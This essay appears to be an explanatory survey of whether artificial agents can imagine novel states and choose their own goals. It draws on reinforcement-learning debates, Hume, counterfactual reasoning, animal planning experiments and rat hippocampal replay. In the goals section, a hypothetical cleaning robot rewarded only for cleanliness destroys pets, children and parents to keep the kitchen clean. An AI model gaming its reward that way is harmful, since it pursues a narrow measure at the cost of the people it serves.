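# Can an artificial agent imagine states that have never existed and set its own goals?

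## The question: recalling past states, imagining new ones and choosing goals

In psychology and artificial intelligence research, imagination is the ability to represent situations other than the current one, whether past, future, distant or merely possible. *Imagination Machines* (Mahadevan, 2018) adopts a handbook definition of it as the capacity to "mentally transcend time, place, and/or circumstance". People can use this ability to set goals. For example, a person can picture a house that nobody has built, decide to build it, and spend the next two years doing so. AI systems learn from data about what has already happened, so researchers disagree about whether they can also represent a state of the world that has never existed, take it as a goal and bring it about. An exchange of papers in 2021 and 2022 set out this disagreement clearly.

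### The claim that reward is enough

The exchange was about reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which an agent (a program, a robot or, by extension, an animal) acts on an environment and learns from what follows. At each time step t, the agent receives an observation O_t and picks an action A_t based on its whole history, H_t = O_1, A_1, ..., A_{t−1}, O_t. It also receives a reward R_t, a single number that measures progress towards a goal at that moment. Its task is to maximise its cumulative reward, which can be a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, a sum that gives later rewards less weight, or an average per step. The agent learns by trying actions and shifting towards those that reward has tended to follow, without being told which are right.

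In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021), all at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence: "Intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". In a real forest, a squirrel whose only aim is to keep its hunger down has to tell good nuts from bad ones, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. On this view, perception, planning, memory and social skills all develop because they help maximise a single reward, so the designer of an artificial agent need not set a separate goal for each.

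Silver and colleagues' best evidence was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for board games. Its reward in Go was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. With only that reward to maximize, it discovered new opening sequences. They conjectured that a powerful enough agent, learning by trial and error in an environment as rich as the human world, would develop general intelligence in the same way. They gave no guarantee about how much experience it would need.

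Sutton had earlier proposed the reward hypothesis, which is about goals rather than abilities. According to it, people can express anything they mean by a goal as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions that goals must meet for this to be true. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which Precup and Singh co-wrote, proves that some tasks cannot be expressed this way when the reward depends only on the present situation and action. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms, turning left or right in each, and its owner accepts left-left and right-right but neither mixture. If the reward depends only on the room and the turn, the two accepted routes together earn the same total as the two mixed routes, because both pairs contain the same four turns. The accepted routes therefore cannot both beat the mixed ones. A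 reward that also took account of the earlier turn would solve the problem. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) raises a related objection, that an agent with conflicting objectives needs a vector of rewards, with an entry for each.

All of this is about which goals a designer can write down for an agent. A more basic objection concerns who does the writing.

### The architect and the bee

Vacslav Glukhov, a researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, thinks that reward maximisation describes the lower forms of behaviour fairly well and the higher ones hardly at all. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) opens its account of foresight with a comparison from Karl Marx, credited in the text only to "a 19th century thinker". Marx wrote in *Capital Volume One* that a bee's cells put many architects to shame, but that even the worst architect differs from the best bee in that he "raises his structure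 in imagination before he erects it in reality".

Glukhov arranges behaviour on a ladder, with reflexes at the bottom. A bee struggling against a window pane is following a built-in policy of heading for the light. Some bees escape by luck, and the others starve. Honeycomb belongs on the same rung because many bees produce it by following one simple rule, and a simple program following such a rule can draw something similar. The next rung is associative learning, in which an agent learns which cues and actions reward tends to follow, without representing any future event. Glukhov's example is a set of matchboxes that learns Hexapawn, a game with six pawns. Each box stands for a position, and moves that led to wins become more likely. He places instincts above this. Even simple social animals can modify them by learning from one another, as when a few bumblebees solve a puzzle and others pick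 up the solution by watching. Foresight is at the top. A driver who wants to get from Palo Alto to San Francisco by 17:00 compares two highways and the local streets in a mental model of the region, and chooses one route before she starts the car.

He also remarks that AlphaZero differs from the matchboxes only in quantity, but the two differ in how they handle new positions. The matchboxes can't choose a move in a position that has no matchbox. AlphaZero's neural network can evaluate positions it has never encountered, and the program looks several moves ahead before choosing a move. Whether or not that counts as foresight, it bears directly on whether an agent can imagine new states.

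The top rung depends on a contrast between improvement and invention. In Glukhov's account, an agent improves by examining past trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and choosing the actions that more often led to good ones. This works when the agent faces the same decision many times, but it works badly in unfamiliar situations, and an average is not much help with a choice the agent makes only once. An inventor instead imagines and selects a future trajectory that is absent from any training data. Glukhov's main example is the block code, a method of correcting errors in transmitted data. He thinks no agent trained to optimise a single reward could have invented it.

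Silver and colleagues would agree with half of this. They think offline learning, in which an agent studies a fixed set of records, can solve only problems that the records already largely solve. For example, a big data set of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to contain all the steps for building a nut harvester. But an agent that keeps acting can try something, see the result, and end up with behaviour very unlike anything in the original data. So Glukhov's definition of improvement fits an offline learner much better than the agent Silver and colleagues had in mind. His objection still holds in one respect, because a pure trial-and-error learner has to stumble on a new state before it can value it, whereas the architect has the building in mind first. Even this may not hold for agents that predict future observations and plan with the predictions. Silver and colleagues mention such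 reinforcement learning agents, but they do not work out how far the predictions can reach beyond experience.

Glukhov claims that the intelligent agent imagines a trajectory found in no training data, sets itself a goal, and commits to that goal even when reward would favor a different course, as people do in marriage, friendship and what he calls chronic entrepreneurship. He tends not to separate these three claims. Marx's passage already contained all three: the structure in imagination, "a purpose of his own", and a will that stays subordinate to this purpose throughout the work.

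Imagining new states and choosing goals can occur separately. Mahadevan describes ALVINN, a self-driving vehicle from 1989 that learned from human driving and used a simple causal model to generate many hypothetical driving situations from each real one. It imagined in a thin sense, but its designers had chosen its goal. A family that decides to go back to last summer's campsite sets itself a goal and imagines nothing new. Commitment requires neither ability, since a soldier can hold a post that someone else picked in a place he knows well. Marx's worker is a mixed case. In the same chapter, the capitalist decides which article the worker will make, but the worker still has the finished article in mind before he begins.

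Commitment is the least developed of the three. Glukhov concedes that it is not yet clear how the mechanism should work, and a program that never revised its plans would count as committed without showing any intelligence.

### Recall, recombination and conceptual novelty

An agent can produce a trajectory found in no training data without achieving much. Most photographs of cats differ from every earlier photograph, and most long games of chess have never occurred before. Mahadevan uses a stricter test, under which a sample is novel only if it comes from a probability distribution other than the one used in training. The training distribution is the range of situations that supplied a system's data, along with how often each occurs, and one more picture of a cat falls well inside it. His test doesn't cover how the agent arrived at the novel sample, which it could do in quite different ways.

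A cook can remember the taste and colour of last Tuesday's lentil soup. This is recall, the representation of a state she has actually met. She can also picture lentil soup with mint, although she has only ever had mint in tea. This is recombination, because she has met every part before and only the arrangement is new. Now suppose she has noticed that soup spoils after a few days, sooner in summer, and has always thought about this in terms of days and heat. One morning it occurs to her that something alive may be multiplying in the pot. Her picture of soup now includes a new variable, the number of these creatures. She can therefore represent soup with none of them in it, sealed in a jar and good for a year, which she could not do before. This is conceptual novelty, a representation that needs a variable or concept the agent did not have.

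The cook is not the first to think of microbes, but that does not matter for judging her abilities. Margaret Boden, who wrote widely on creativity and computers, distinguished what is new to the person who thinks of it from what is new in history, as Langland-Hassan explains in *Explaining Imagination* (2020). Anything new in history is also new to the person who thinks of it, but the reverse is often false. If an AI system's training data included a large part of the internet, an idea that looks original may already appear in some forgotten document in that data. An idea that is new in history is then useful evidence that the system thought of it itself, because it cannot have read the idea anywhere.

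Boden also sorted creativity by how it works, into three kinds that Langland-Hassan calls combinatorial, explorative and transformational. Combinatorial creativity combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system, so it is a form of recombination. Explorative creativity works within fixed rules, like a new line of attack in chess. It is also recombination, but on a scale that can surprise even the person who wrote the rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules, as when poets drop rhyme or Jimi Hendrix turns amplifier feedback into music. This is close to conceptual novelty but not quite the same, because a poet can drop a rule without acquiring a new concept. Langland-Hassan expects many borderline cases.

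David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, would have doubted that the cook did more than recombine familiar things. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, he wrote that thought can only combine, rearrange, enlarge or shrink what experience has supplied, even though it seems to have no limits. When we think of a golden mountain, for example, we join two ideas we already had, gold and mountain. His first argument was that every idea can be broken down into simple ideas, each copied from an earlier impression (his word for a live sensation or feeling), and he challenged anyone who disagreed to produce an idea that can't. His second was that people who lack a sense also lack the ideas that go with it, so a blind man has no notion of colour unless he gains his sight.

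On this view, the cook's microbe is just an animal made very small. She can accept that and still have done something new, because a new variable can be built from old ideas. Hume's question is what an idea is ultimately made of, while conceptual novelty depends on whether the agent's working picture of the world had a place for the thing.

Hume then supplied a counterexample to his own view. Suppose a man has seen every colour except one shade of blue. When the other blues are laid out from deepest to lightest, he notices a gap where two neighbouring shades differ more than the rest do. Hume thought the man could imagine the missing shade. He granted that this shows that simple ideas do not always come from impressions, but dismissed the case as "so singular" that it should not disturb the general rule. Yet a mind that can fill a gap among blues can presumably fill one among musical tones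 or degrees of saltiness, so the case is hardly singular. The exception also does little to set humans above machines, because working out a missing value from the values on either side of it is interpolation, which statistical models do routinely.

If Hume is even nearly right, humans recombine too, so the objection "It only recombines its data" applies to them as well as to machines. The contrast between humans and machines then needs another basis. It might lie in how an agent finds the one useful combination among countless useless ones, what it does with that combination, or whose purposes the process serves.

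### What would have happened

Picturing a state is easier than working out how to reach it. Hume thought that we can learn what causes what only from experience, so even Adam, with perfect powers of reason, could not have told from the look of water that it would drown him. An agent that wants to bring about a state it has never encountered must apply what it knows about causes to a case that has not occurred.

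The most exact form of such reasoning is the counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened in a given episode had one thing been different. Mahadevan calls the ability to reason this way a hallmark of imagination. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics now used in causal reasoning, defined a counterfactual by three steps. The first, abduction, is to work out the unmeasured background conditions from the evidence in the episode. The second, action, is to set the variable in question to its new value, regardless of what normally determines it. The third, prediction, is to compute the outcome in the altered model with the same background conditions.

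Suppose a tomato plant's growth in centimetres is y = 2x + u, where x is the number of spoons of fertiliser it received and u is the effect of everything else, such as its soil and light. For one plant, x = 1 and y = 5.

- Abduction: 5 = 2 × 1 + u, so u = 3.
- Action: set x = 2.
- Prediction: y = 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

If this plant had received two spoons, it would have grown 7 centimetres. If u averages zero across all plants, the best guess for a new plant given two spoons is 4 centimetres, because nothing is known about that specific plant. Planning is similar to the counterfactual, but it concerns the future. The agent infers present conditions, supposes an action and computes what would follow.

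Nobody ever saw the plant at 7 centimetres, but the answer is still recombination because it uses only the variables x, y and u. It is also only as accurate as the equation. If a second spoon of fertiliser burns the roots, the calculation still gives 7, and repeating the three steps more carefully will not reveal the mistake. To find it, the gardener would have to try the second spoon or think of the roots, which the equation leaves out.

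### Whose goal it is

An assigned goal is one that a designer or user gives to the agent. Silver and colleagues give the example of an agent that receives a reward of +1 for every round pebble it collects. To earn more reward, they suggest, the agent might learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, develop new technology or build a corporation. These are instrumental goals, which the agent adopts because they serve another goal. The technology might never have existed before, so an agent with an assigned goal could still reach novel states. But it would value the technology and the corporation only for the pebbles they bring in, and would have reason to close the corporation if it could collect more by hand.

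A self-generated goal is one that the agent produces and selects itself. An instrumental goal can also be the agent's own idea, but whether it was worth having depends on a higher goal, which someone else assigned in the quarry example.

A machine's goals could be its own even though people built the mechanism that produces them. Langland-Hassan answers a parallel objection about creativity by arguing that no human being is responsible for his own creation either, and that we would be no less creative if an intelligent designer had made us. Similarly, evolution built the human mechanism for wanting things, but a woman who takes up the cello at fifty has still chosen that goal herself.

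A defender of *Reward is enough* could reply that the cello serves some deeper reward, such as enjoyment or standing, and that every human goal is ultimately instrumental. Glukhov addresses a similar argument about entrepreneurs, most of whom do badly financially from innovation. One can add "calling" and "personal fulfillment" to their reward until innovation appears worthwhile, but he argues that it is then impossible to identify what they are maximising, or how they would know that they were maximising it. His position seems stronger, because a reward that anyone can adjust afterwards to fit whatever a person did cannot explain their behaviour. The reply does have force when someone has fixed the reward in advance, as with the pebbles.

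In 2018, Mahadevan made a related distinction between solving problems and creating them. He wrote that reinforcement learning had sophisticated methods for solving stated problems, but that a human had to supply the reward function. As an early example of problem creation, he cited AM, a program by Doug Lenat that conjectured many interesting theorems in elementary number theory but could not prove any of them. A set of McGill University lecture slides, *Reward is Enough*, includes the alternative slogan "Interaction + Goals are enough", which is probably easier to accept but leaves open where the goals come from.

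The measure of success can also differ from the goal that people had in mind. Silver and colleagues describe a kitchen robot whose only reward is for cleanliness. Glukhov replies that such a robot might destroy the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents, which would keep the kitchen clean for good. The robot need never have experienced a kitchen in that state. It would have reached a new state on its own and scored perfectly, because the measure left out nearly everything its owners cared about.

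### Four questions

Claims about imagination in a jay, a child or a program usually combine several of these issues. We can address them separately with four questions, using AlphaZero as a convenient test case.

1. Was the state new to the agent? To answer, one has to know what the agent had met before, in its life or in its training data. AlphaZero passes easily, since it regularly reaches board positions that never came up in its training games.

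2. How did the agent construct it? The options are recall, recombination and conceptual novelty. AlphaZero gets its future positions by applying legal moves to the present one, which is recombination. Whether its network also formed new concepts is harder to say. Silver and colleagues credit it with abilities, such as balancing influence against territory, that earlier researchers had not managed to formalise satisfactorily.

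3. Did the representation guide action? An idle picture does not count, and neither does a purpose that an observer reads into the behaviour afterwards. AlphaZero chooses its move by comparing the positions that each move could lead to.

4. Who chose the goal and the standard of success? DeepMind's researchers chose both when they set the reward at +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero can find a way of winning that no human player has thought of, but it has no way of deciding that it would rather play for a draw.

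## Jays, ravens and apes that prepare for later needs

Some animals prepare for needs they don't yet have, and no designer sets their goals the way DeepMind's researchers set AlphaZero's. They are therefore a natural place to look for an agent that imagines a future state and acts on it. But an animal can prepare for the future without imagining it. A young bird that flies south in autumn escapes a winter it has never experienced, because natural selection favoured birds that leave. A dog that fetches its lead may only be repeating something that led to a walk before. Psychologists are looking for episodic foresight, which means representing a particular future event and acting now because of it. After about twenty years of experiments, they still disagree about whether any animal other than humans has it.

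### A need the animal does not feel yet

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can set aside what they want now and act for a later need. Other animals may hoard food or carry tools, but on this view instinct or a present desire always drives them. *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking* (Thom and Clayton, 2015) describes disproving the hypothesis as the "gold standard" of research on animal planning. The reasoning is that an agent that experiences a future scene in advance should also feel some of the desires that go with it, and those desires can then influence what it does now. Someone who has just finished a large dinner can still buy bread for breakfast. If a jay with a full stomach stores food for a morning when it will be hungry, present hunger cannot be the reason.

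Passing such a test would still not prove that the jay imagined the morning. The hypothesis is about motivation, and a jay with a full stomach could store food in the right place merely because it had been rewarded for storing food there before. A convincing experiment has to rule out past reward as well as current hunger.

### What scrub jays remember and where they store food

Scrub jays, members of the crow family, hide surplus food and come back for it later. In 1998, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let them bury peanuts and wax worms, then dig for them after 4 or 124 hours, according to *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and time. Jays prefer fresh worms to peanuts, but worms rot. *Why might animals remember?* reports that the birds dug up recently buried worms before peanuts, but chose the peanuts when the worms had had time to decay. To do this, they had to use information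 about what they had buried, where, and how long ago. Psychologists call this episodic-like rather than episodic memory because behaviour alone cannot show whether a jay relives burying the food as a person might.

Jays also change what they expect of their stores of one kind of food if they find that some of it has rotted at an unexpected rate. So they have some way of estimating the present state of a worm they cannot see, beyond remembering it as they last saw it.

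In 2007 Raby and colleagues, including Clayton and Dickinson, tested whether jays can use such knowledge for the future. On alternate mornings they shut each of eight jays for two hours in one of two rooms. The jays always got breakfast in one room and never in the other. During this phase they got only powdered food, which they could not store, so they could not learn that storing food in either room was useful. Then, on a single evening and without warning, the experimenters gave them whole food items after they had eaten their fill. According to *Time in mind*, the jays stored about 16.3 items on average in the room without breakfast and about 5.4 in the other.

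A jay might simply store food in places that it associates with hunger. The group tested this with a second experiment in which both rooms provided breakfast, but each room always served a different food from the other. According to the summary in *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use* (Bräuer and Call, 2015), the jays mostly stored each food in the room where they would not get it in the morning. Hunger cannot explain that pattern, because neither room had left them hungry.

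However, a jay would pass both tests by following a simpler rule, which is to store each food wherever that food has been scarce. This rule refers only to the past, and evolution might well have built something like it into birds that depend on their stores. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* notes that Eurasian jays survive a long, harsh season mainly on food they hid the season before. Scrub jays will even store stones when they have nothing suitable to hide, which looks more like compulsive behavior than planning.

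Later results are mixed. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a review from 2025, notes that Canada jays did not behave as Raby's scrub jays had. It also describes experiments that use specific satiety, an animal's tendency to prefer other foods for a while after eating a lot of one. These experiments suggest that Eurasian jays can store food for a later appetite that conflicts with their current one. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* explains that Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis, two psychologists sceptical of animal foresight, rejected a similar claim about scrub jays because the birds did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable.

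Scrub jays also don't seem to mind how long they must wait. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays* reports that they stored about as much food when they could recover it after one hour as after 25 or 49 hours. The three delays may have suited the birds equally well, or the birds may not have represented the delay at all. Raby's experiment is still the hardest of the animal results to explain by past reward, but scrub jays have a strong inborn tendency to store food.

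### Tools saved for an hour or a night

Other researchers have tested animals with tools, which have less to do with any food-storing instinct. The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed the spoon test, named after an Estonian tale in which a girl dreams of a pudding she can't eat because she has no spoon. The next night she puts a spoon under her pillow. According to *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory*, an animal passes if it picks up a tool in one place and keeps it for a future need in another, with nothing present to prompt it.

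In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Mulcahy and Call tested whether bonobos and orangutans would keep a tool they needed later. They used five of each, according to Scientific American. Science News' *Mental Leap* describes the procedure. An ape first learned to release grapes from a container by pushing a plastic pipe into a slot. It was then shown the container behind a transparent panel, along with the pipe and three useless objects, and could take objects away when it left. An hour later, the experimenters removed the panel and any objects the ape had left behind, and let it back in. Three bonobos and three orangutans did this 16 times each. They got the grapes in 7 trials on average, but one ape succeeded 15 times and another only twice. The best bonobo and the best orangutan then had to wait overnight, and brought the right tool about half the time. In a further test, apes succeeded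 even though they couldn't see the container while choosing.

Daniel Povinelli, who studies ape cognition, was not persuaded. The apes had practised with the pipe but had no experience of the other objects, which, he told Science News, "might as well be books of Shakespeare". Most of the apes also didn't bring the pipe back consistently until about halfway through, as they would if they were gradually learning that having it led to grapes.

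Mulcahy and Call had tried to exclude this explanation. They gave four other apes food for coming back with the tool, but no task to use it on. If apes carry a tool merely because food follows, these four should have carried it too, but two never did and the other two seldom did. This counts against Povinelli's explanation, though with only four animals it isn't decisive. In the most suggestive event, which nobody had planned, an orangutan came back with the wrong tool and reshaped it until it worked. But the container was already in front of it, so the act shows skill with tools more clearly than foresight.

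### Ravens, stones and tokens

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, studied planning in ravens, which do not habitually use tools and have never traded in the wild. They tested five hand-raised ravens, four in each of two tasks. In one task, the ravens learned in a few trials to open a box of food with a stone. In the other, they learned over 35 trials to swap a token for food with a person. The ravens also had time to learn that certain other objects were useless.

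Before the first test, each raven saw the box, or the person asking for the token, when it didn't have the object it needed. An hour later, in a different place, it could choose from a tray containing that object and three useless ones. The box or the person came back 15 minutes after that. In other tests the wait was 17 hours, or the tray also held a piece of dog kibble that the bird could eat at once. The table adds up the individual birds' choices and lists the tests in the order the ravens took them.

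| Wait before use | Kibble on the tray | Stone chosen | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | no | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 15 minutes | yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| 17 hours | no | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| none | yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

A bird choosing at random would pick the useful object a quarter of the time, or a fifth of the time when the tray also held kibble. When the tray held kibble but no useful object, the ravens took the kibble every time, so they wanted it.

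Kabadayi and Osvath rely on two results in particular. All the birds chose correctly on their first trial in each task, before they could have learned from the consequences. They also chose the object more often when they could use it at once than when they had to wait. If the object had only an "intrinsic value" for them, the delay should have made no difference. The ravens did better than four-year-old children in a comparable task, which could mean that ravens are remarkable planners or that the task can be solved without planning.

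### How a token can gain value without an imagined future

Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf soon published a critique attributing the ravens' behaviour to associative learning. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, turned this explanation into a simulation. The simulation relies on conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding in itself. A rabbit that has often heard a click before getting food will learn to do things that produce only the click.

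Lind's simulated animal stores a learned value w(S) for each stimulus S, such as the sight of a token, and a value v(S→B) for responding to S with behaviour B. Suppose it does B and then meets a new stimulus S′. It updates both values:

Δw(S) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Δv(S→B) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Here u is an inborn value, which food has and a token does not, and α sets the speed of learning. Both equations move the old value part of the way towards the value of whatever came next. Lind sets α to 0.2, the value of the good food to 6 and the value of the kibble to 2. If we ignore his small penalty for each action and start the learned values of the token and the person at zero, training goes as follows.

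1. The raven gives the token to the person and gets food. The value of seeing the person rises from 0 to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.
2. On the next trial the raven picks up the token and then sees the person, a sight now worth 1.2. The value of the token rises from 0 to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24.
3. The food keeps raising the value of the person, and the person keeps raising the value of the token. After 35 trials both are close to 6.
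4. The raven now finds the token and the kibble on a tray. Taking the token has a value of nearly 6 and taking the kibble a value of 2. Lind's rule favours the more valuable action but allows some exploration, and between these two it picks the token about 98% of the time.

The simulated bird chooses an object it can use only later over the food in front of it. It does so because of the value the object gained in the past, and the calculation doesn't represent the later exchange.

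Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study, and the results broadly matched the real ones. They also suggest an answer to both of Kabadayi and Osvath's arguments. The ravens could be expected to choose correctly the first time, because training had given the stone and the token their value before the first test. They could also do better without a delay even if they had no sense of time, because they then got food immediately every time they took the object, whereas with a delay they got it only every second time. The simulated animals did better in the raven study than in the ape study, as the real animals had. The ravens had received more training than the apes and had also learned which objects were useless.

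Some kinds of associative learning cannot do this. When Lind removed the learned values of stimuli and left only links between a stimulus and a response, the simulated ravens increasingly took the kibble. Researchers who say that simple conditioning cannot explain the results are therefore right about the simplest kind, but conditioned reinforcement is also a common kind of learning, which dog trainers use every day.

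The simulation has weaknesses too. It underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone, and its worst fit was to Mulcahy and Call's control test, where it predicted that apes would bring the tool more often than they did. Lind says that a larger penalty for carrying the tool would reduce the gap, but an adjustment made after seeing the data is weak support. He also assumes that the animals already have everyday knowledge, such as where things are and how to hold them, and he leaves out food-storing experiments because his model does not cover them. He concludes only that nobody can rule out associative learning as the source of the ape and raven results. Foresight could still have produced them, but they are poor evidence for it if a learner without foresight would do much the same.

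In their 2018 reply to Redshaw and colleagues, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope" in areas for which the animal has no predisposition. Lind replies that his model meets this definition, although it cannot simulate different outcomes or travel mentally in time. He seems to be right, so the definition is too weak for the question here, because it does not require the animal to represent any future event. Osvath and Persson had already acknowledged this problem in *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013), where they accept that after so much training, an ape might pick the exchange item simply because it had become a heavily reinforced stimulus.

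### Controls that would separate the explanations

Lind recommends testing animals under extinction, which means withholding rewards during the tests so that the animals cannot learn from them. This would stop an object from gaining value during the tests, but it would not remove the value it had gained in training.

A better control would use two objects with the same history of reward. Suppose a raven has earned equally good food equally often by opening a box with a stone and by trading a token to a person. One evening it sees someone take the box away for good, and the next morning only the person who takes tokens will come. The two objects have the same learned value, so Lind's simulated bird would choose between them at random. A raven that represented the coming morning would take the token. The raven should see the box removed only once, because with repetition the removal could become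 a cue for picking up the token. Raby's experiment is valuable for the same reason, since the jays had only one evening to store food and no earlier reward for doing so.

*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) tested whether crows would choose the right tool for a later task. The crows saw an apparatus with food in it, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The paper concludes that crows can plan for specific future events. Taylor and Suddendorf, who had criticised the raven study, were co-authors, which adds some weight to this conclusion. But the crows had learned this sequence before the test, so seeing a particular apparatus could have prompted them to choose a particular tool. Ruling this out would require a test with an apparatus and a tool that had never been paired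 before.

Two other critics, Roberts and Feeney, had suggested that apes choose a tool because they understand what it is good for, without anticipating its use. Bräuer and Call therefore gave 25 apes only two soft wooden boards, from which they could split off sticks. The apes had eight minutes to prepare before they got brief access to a row of eight tubes. Each stick could push one grape out of a tube and was then lost. The apes needed eight sticks, one or none, depending on where the grapes were, and they made sticks in advance mainly when they needed eight. So they were not simply picking up something that already had value. But they prepared fewer than two sticks per trial even when they needed eight, and the apparatus stood in front of them while they worked, so seeing the grapes may have been enough to make them start splitting wood.

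More recently, *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use* reports that some captive bonobos in semi-natural conditions arrived at a feeding device already carrying tools or suitable material. The paper interprets this as a sign that the animals formed mental representations of tools for a predicted need. The observation is valuable because the bonobos fetched the tools from elsewhere rather than choosing them from a tray. However, a bonobo that has got food from the device before might carry a stick there out of habit, so this evidence is not conclusive either.

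### Familiar events and inherited needs

The future events in these experiments were all close variants of something the animal had already experienced. The ravens had exchanged tokens for food many times before they had to save one, and only the wait and the place were new, so recall would be enough. Raby's jays might have gone slightly further. They knew which room had no breakfast and what stored food was, but they had never woken up in that room to find food they had hidden there. If they represented such a morning, they did it by recombining what they already knew, and nothing in their behaviour requires a new concept.

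All these animals acted in ways that suited their future needs, but it is much less certain that a representation of the future guided them. The jays provide the best evidence for such a representation, but even they might have been following a rule to store food where it had been scarce.

The animals did not choose what to want, because evolution made them hungry and the experimenters decided which object would lead to food and which choice counted as correct. In her ninth trial with the stone, one female raven invented a way to get the same food by opening the box without it. Kabadayi and Osvath therefore left her out of the later stone tests.

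A male chimpanzee in a zoo comes closer to having a project of his own. Bräuer and Call cite a 2012 report by Osvath and Karvonen that he broke pieces of cement off his enclosure and hid them under hay before visitors arrived, so that he could throw the pieces at them later. No experimenter had set him this task, and his keepers tried to take the pieces away. But this is only one animal, and throwing things at strangers may come from an inherited drive to intimidate them.

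## The hippocampus: one brain system for remembering and imagining

The experiments with jays, ravens and apes could not establish whether the animals represented a future event, because a learned value or an inherited rule can lead to the same choice. In rats, neuroscientists can look for the representation in the brain. They mainly study the hippocampus, a structure deep in each half of the brain that people need to form new memories of events. If it also helps construct events that have not happened, remembering and imagining are less separate than Glukhov's contrast between past and invented trajectories suggests.

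### Reading a path from a rat that is standing still

A rat's hippocampus contains many place cells, neurons that each fire mainly when the rat is in one part of its surroundings. As the rat runs down a corridor, its place cells fire one after another in an order that matches the route. When it later stops to eat or falls asleep, the same cells sometimes fire again in the same order, or in reverse. This is called replay, and it usually comes with a sharp-wave ripple, a short burst of fast electrical waves in the hippocampus. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* cites recordings in which replayed paths progressed about 15 to 20 times faster than the rat's average movement.

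To read a path from this activity, researchers first let the rat explore and measure how often each cell fires at each place. They then take a very short window of activity while the rat stands still, and ask which place would best explain it. If cell i normally fires f_i(x) times a second at place x, and fired n_i times in a window of τ seconds, the score for that place is

U(x) = f_1(x)^n_1 × f_2(x)^n_2 × ... × e^(−τ[f_1(x) + f_2(x) + ...])

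Dividing this by the total score for all places gives the probability of x. The formula assumes that every place is equally likely beforehand and that the cells fire independently.

Suppose there are only two cells and two places. Cell 1 fires 20 times a second at the door and twice a second at the window, and cell 2 does the opposite. Over 20 milliseconds, cell 1 fires once and cell 2 is silent. The exponential term is the same for both places, so the scores have a ratio of 20 to 2, and the probability of the door is 20/22, or 91%. In the next 20 milliseconds only cell 2 fires, which makes the window 91% likely. The decoded path runs from the door to the window, although the rat has not moved.

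Almost any burst of firing can be decoded as some series of places, so researchers need to rule out chance. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, counted a burst as a path only if the decoded place moved less than 20 centimetres at each step and ended at least 40 centimetres from where it began. They repeated the analysis 5,000 times with the cells' identities shuffled to see how often such a path would appear by chance.

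### Paths the rat had never run

Replay of a route that a rat has just run is a form of recall. Gupta, van der Meer and colleagues (2010) found in *Hippocampal Replay is Not a Simple Function of Experience* that rats also replay routes they have not just run. The rats ran through a figure-eight maze. According to IGERT, an American graduate training programme, they always ran up the central stem and then, depending on the session, had to turn left at the top every time, turn right every time, or alternate.

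According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Gupta was a student, the rats replayed their less-travelled route more than the one they spent most of their time on. If replay only rehearsed experience, the more frequent route should have dominated. The decoded paths also included a shortcut across the top of the maze that no rat had ever taken. IGERT's *Hippocampal Replay Isn't Just Rehearsal* explains that the shortcut combined a reversed sequence leading back towards the stem with a forward sequence leading away from it on the other side.

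This is a very pure case of recombination, because the rat had already been to every place on the shortcut and only the connection was new. Gupta suggested that such connections might let an animal plan new routes through surroundings it has only partly explored.

However, a new path can arise without planning. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure facilitates spatial learning* describes a simulated agent that ran left, right and alternating laps in a simplified version of the maze. Its replay selected stored experiences partly at random, according to how strongly it had stored them, and this was enough to produce shortcuts. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* similarly treats replay as the reactivation of memories by context, and explains in this way why rats replay the side of a maze they have not just visited. We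 can therefore conclude from a novel sequence that the hippocampus can recombine places, but not whether the rat had any use for the result.

### Sequences that lead to a goal

Pfeiffer and Foster looked for a use for this hippocampal activity by putting four rats, one at a time, in an open arena two metres square with 36 small wells in the floor. A rat first had to search for chocolate milk in a well it could not predict. It could then get more from a "home" well, which stayed in the same place all day and moved the next day. In the first 19 trials of each day, the unpredictable well was never the same twice, so every trip home was a new combination of start and goal. The rats reached the home well faster and by shorter routes than the other wells, which means they remembered where it was and couldn't simply find the milk by smell.

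The researchers recorded between 103 and 250 active cells in each session and found 2,028 decoded paths over two days. The paths lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered up to two metres. When a rat was away from home, they ended at the home well more often than anywhere else, and when the well moved on the second day, the most common endpoint moved with it. Places where the rats had spent longer did not show the same effect, so time spent at the well does not explain it.

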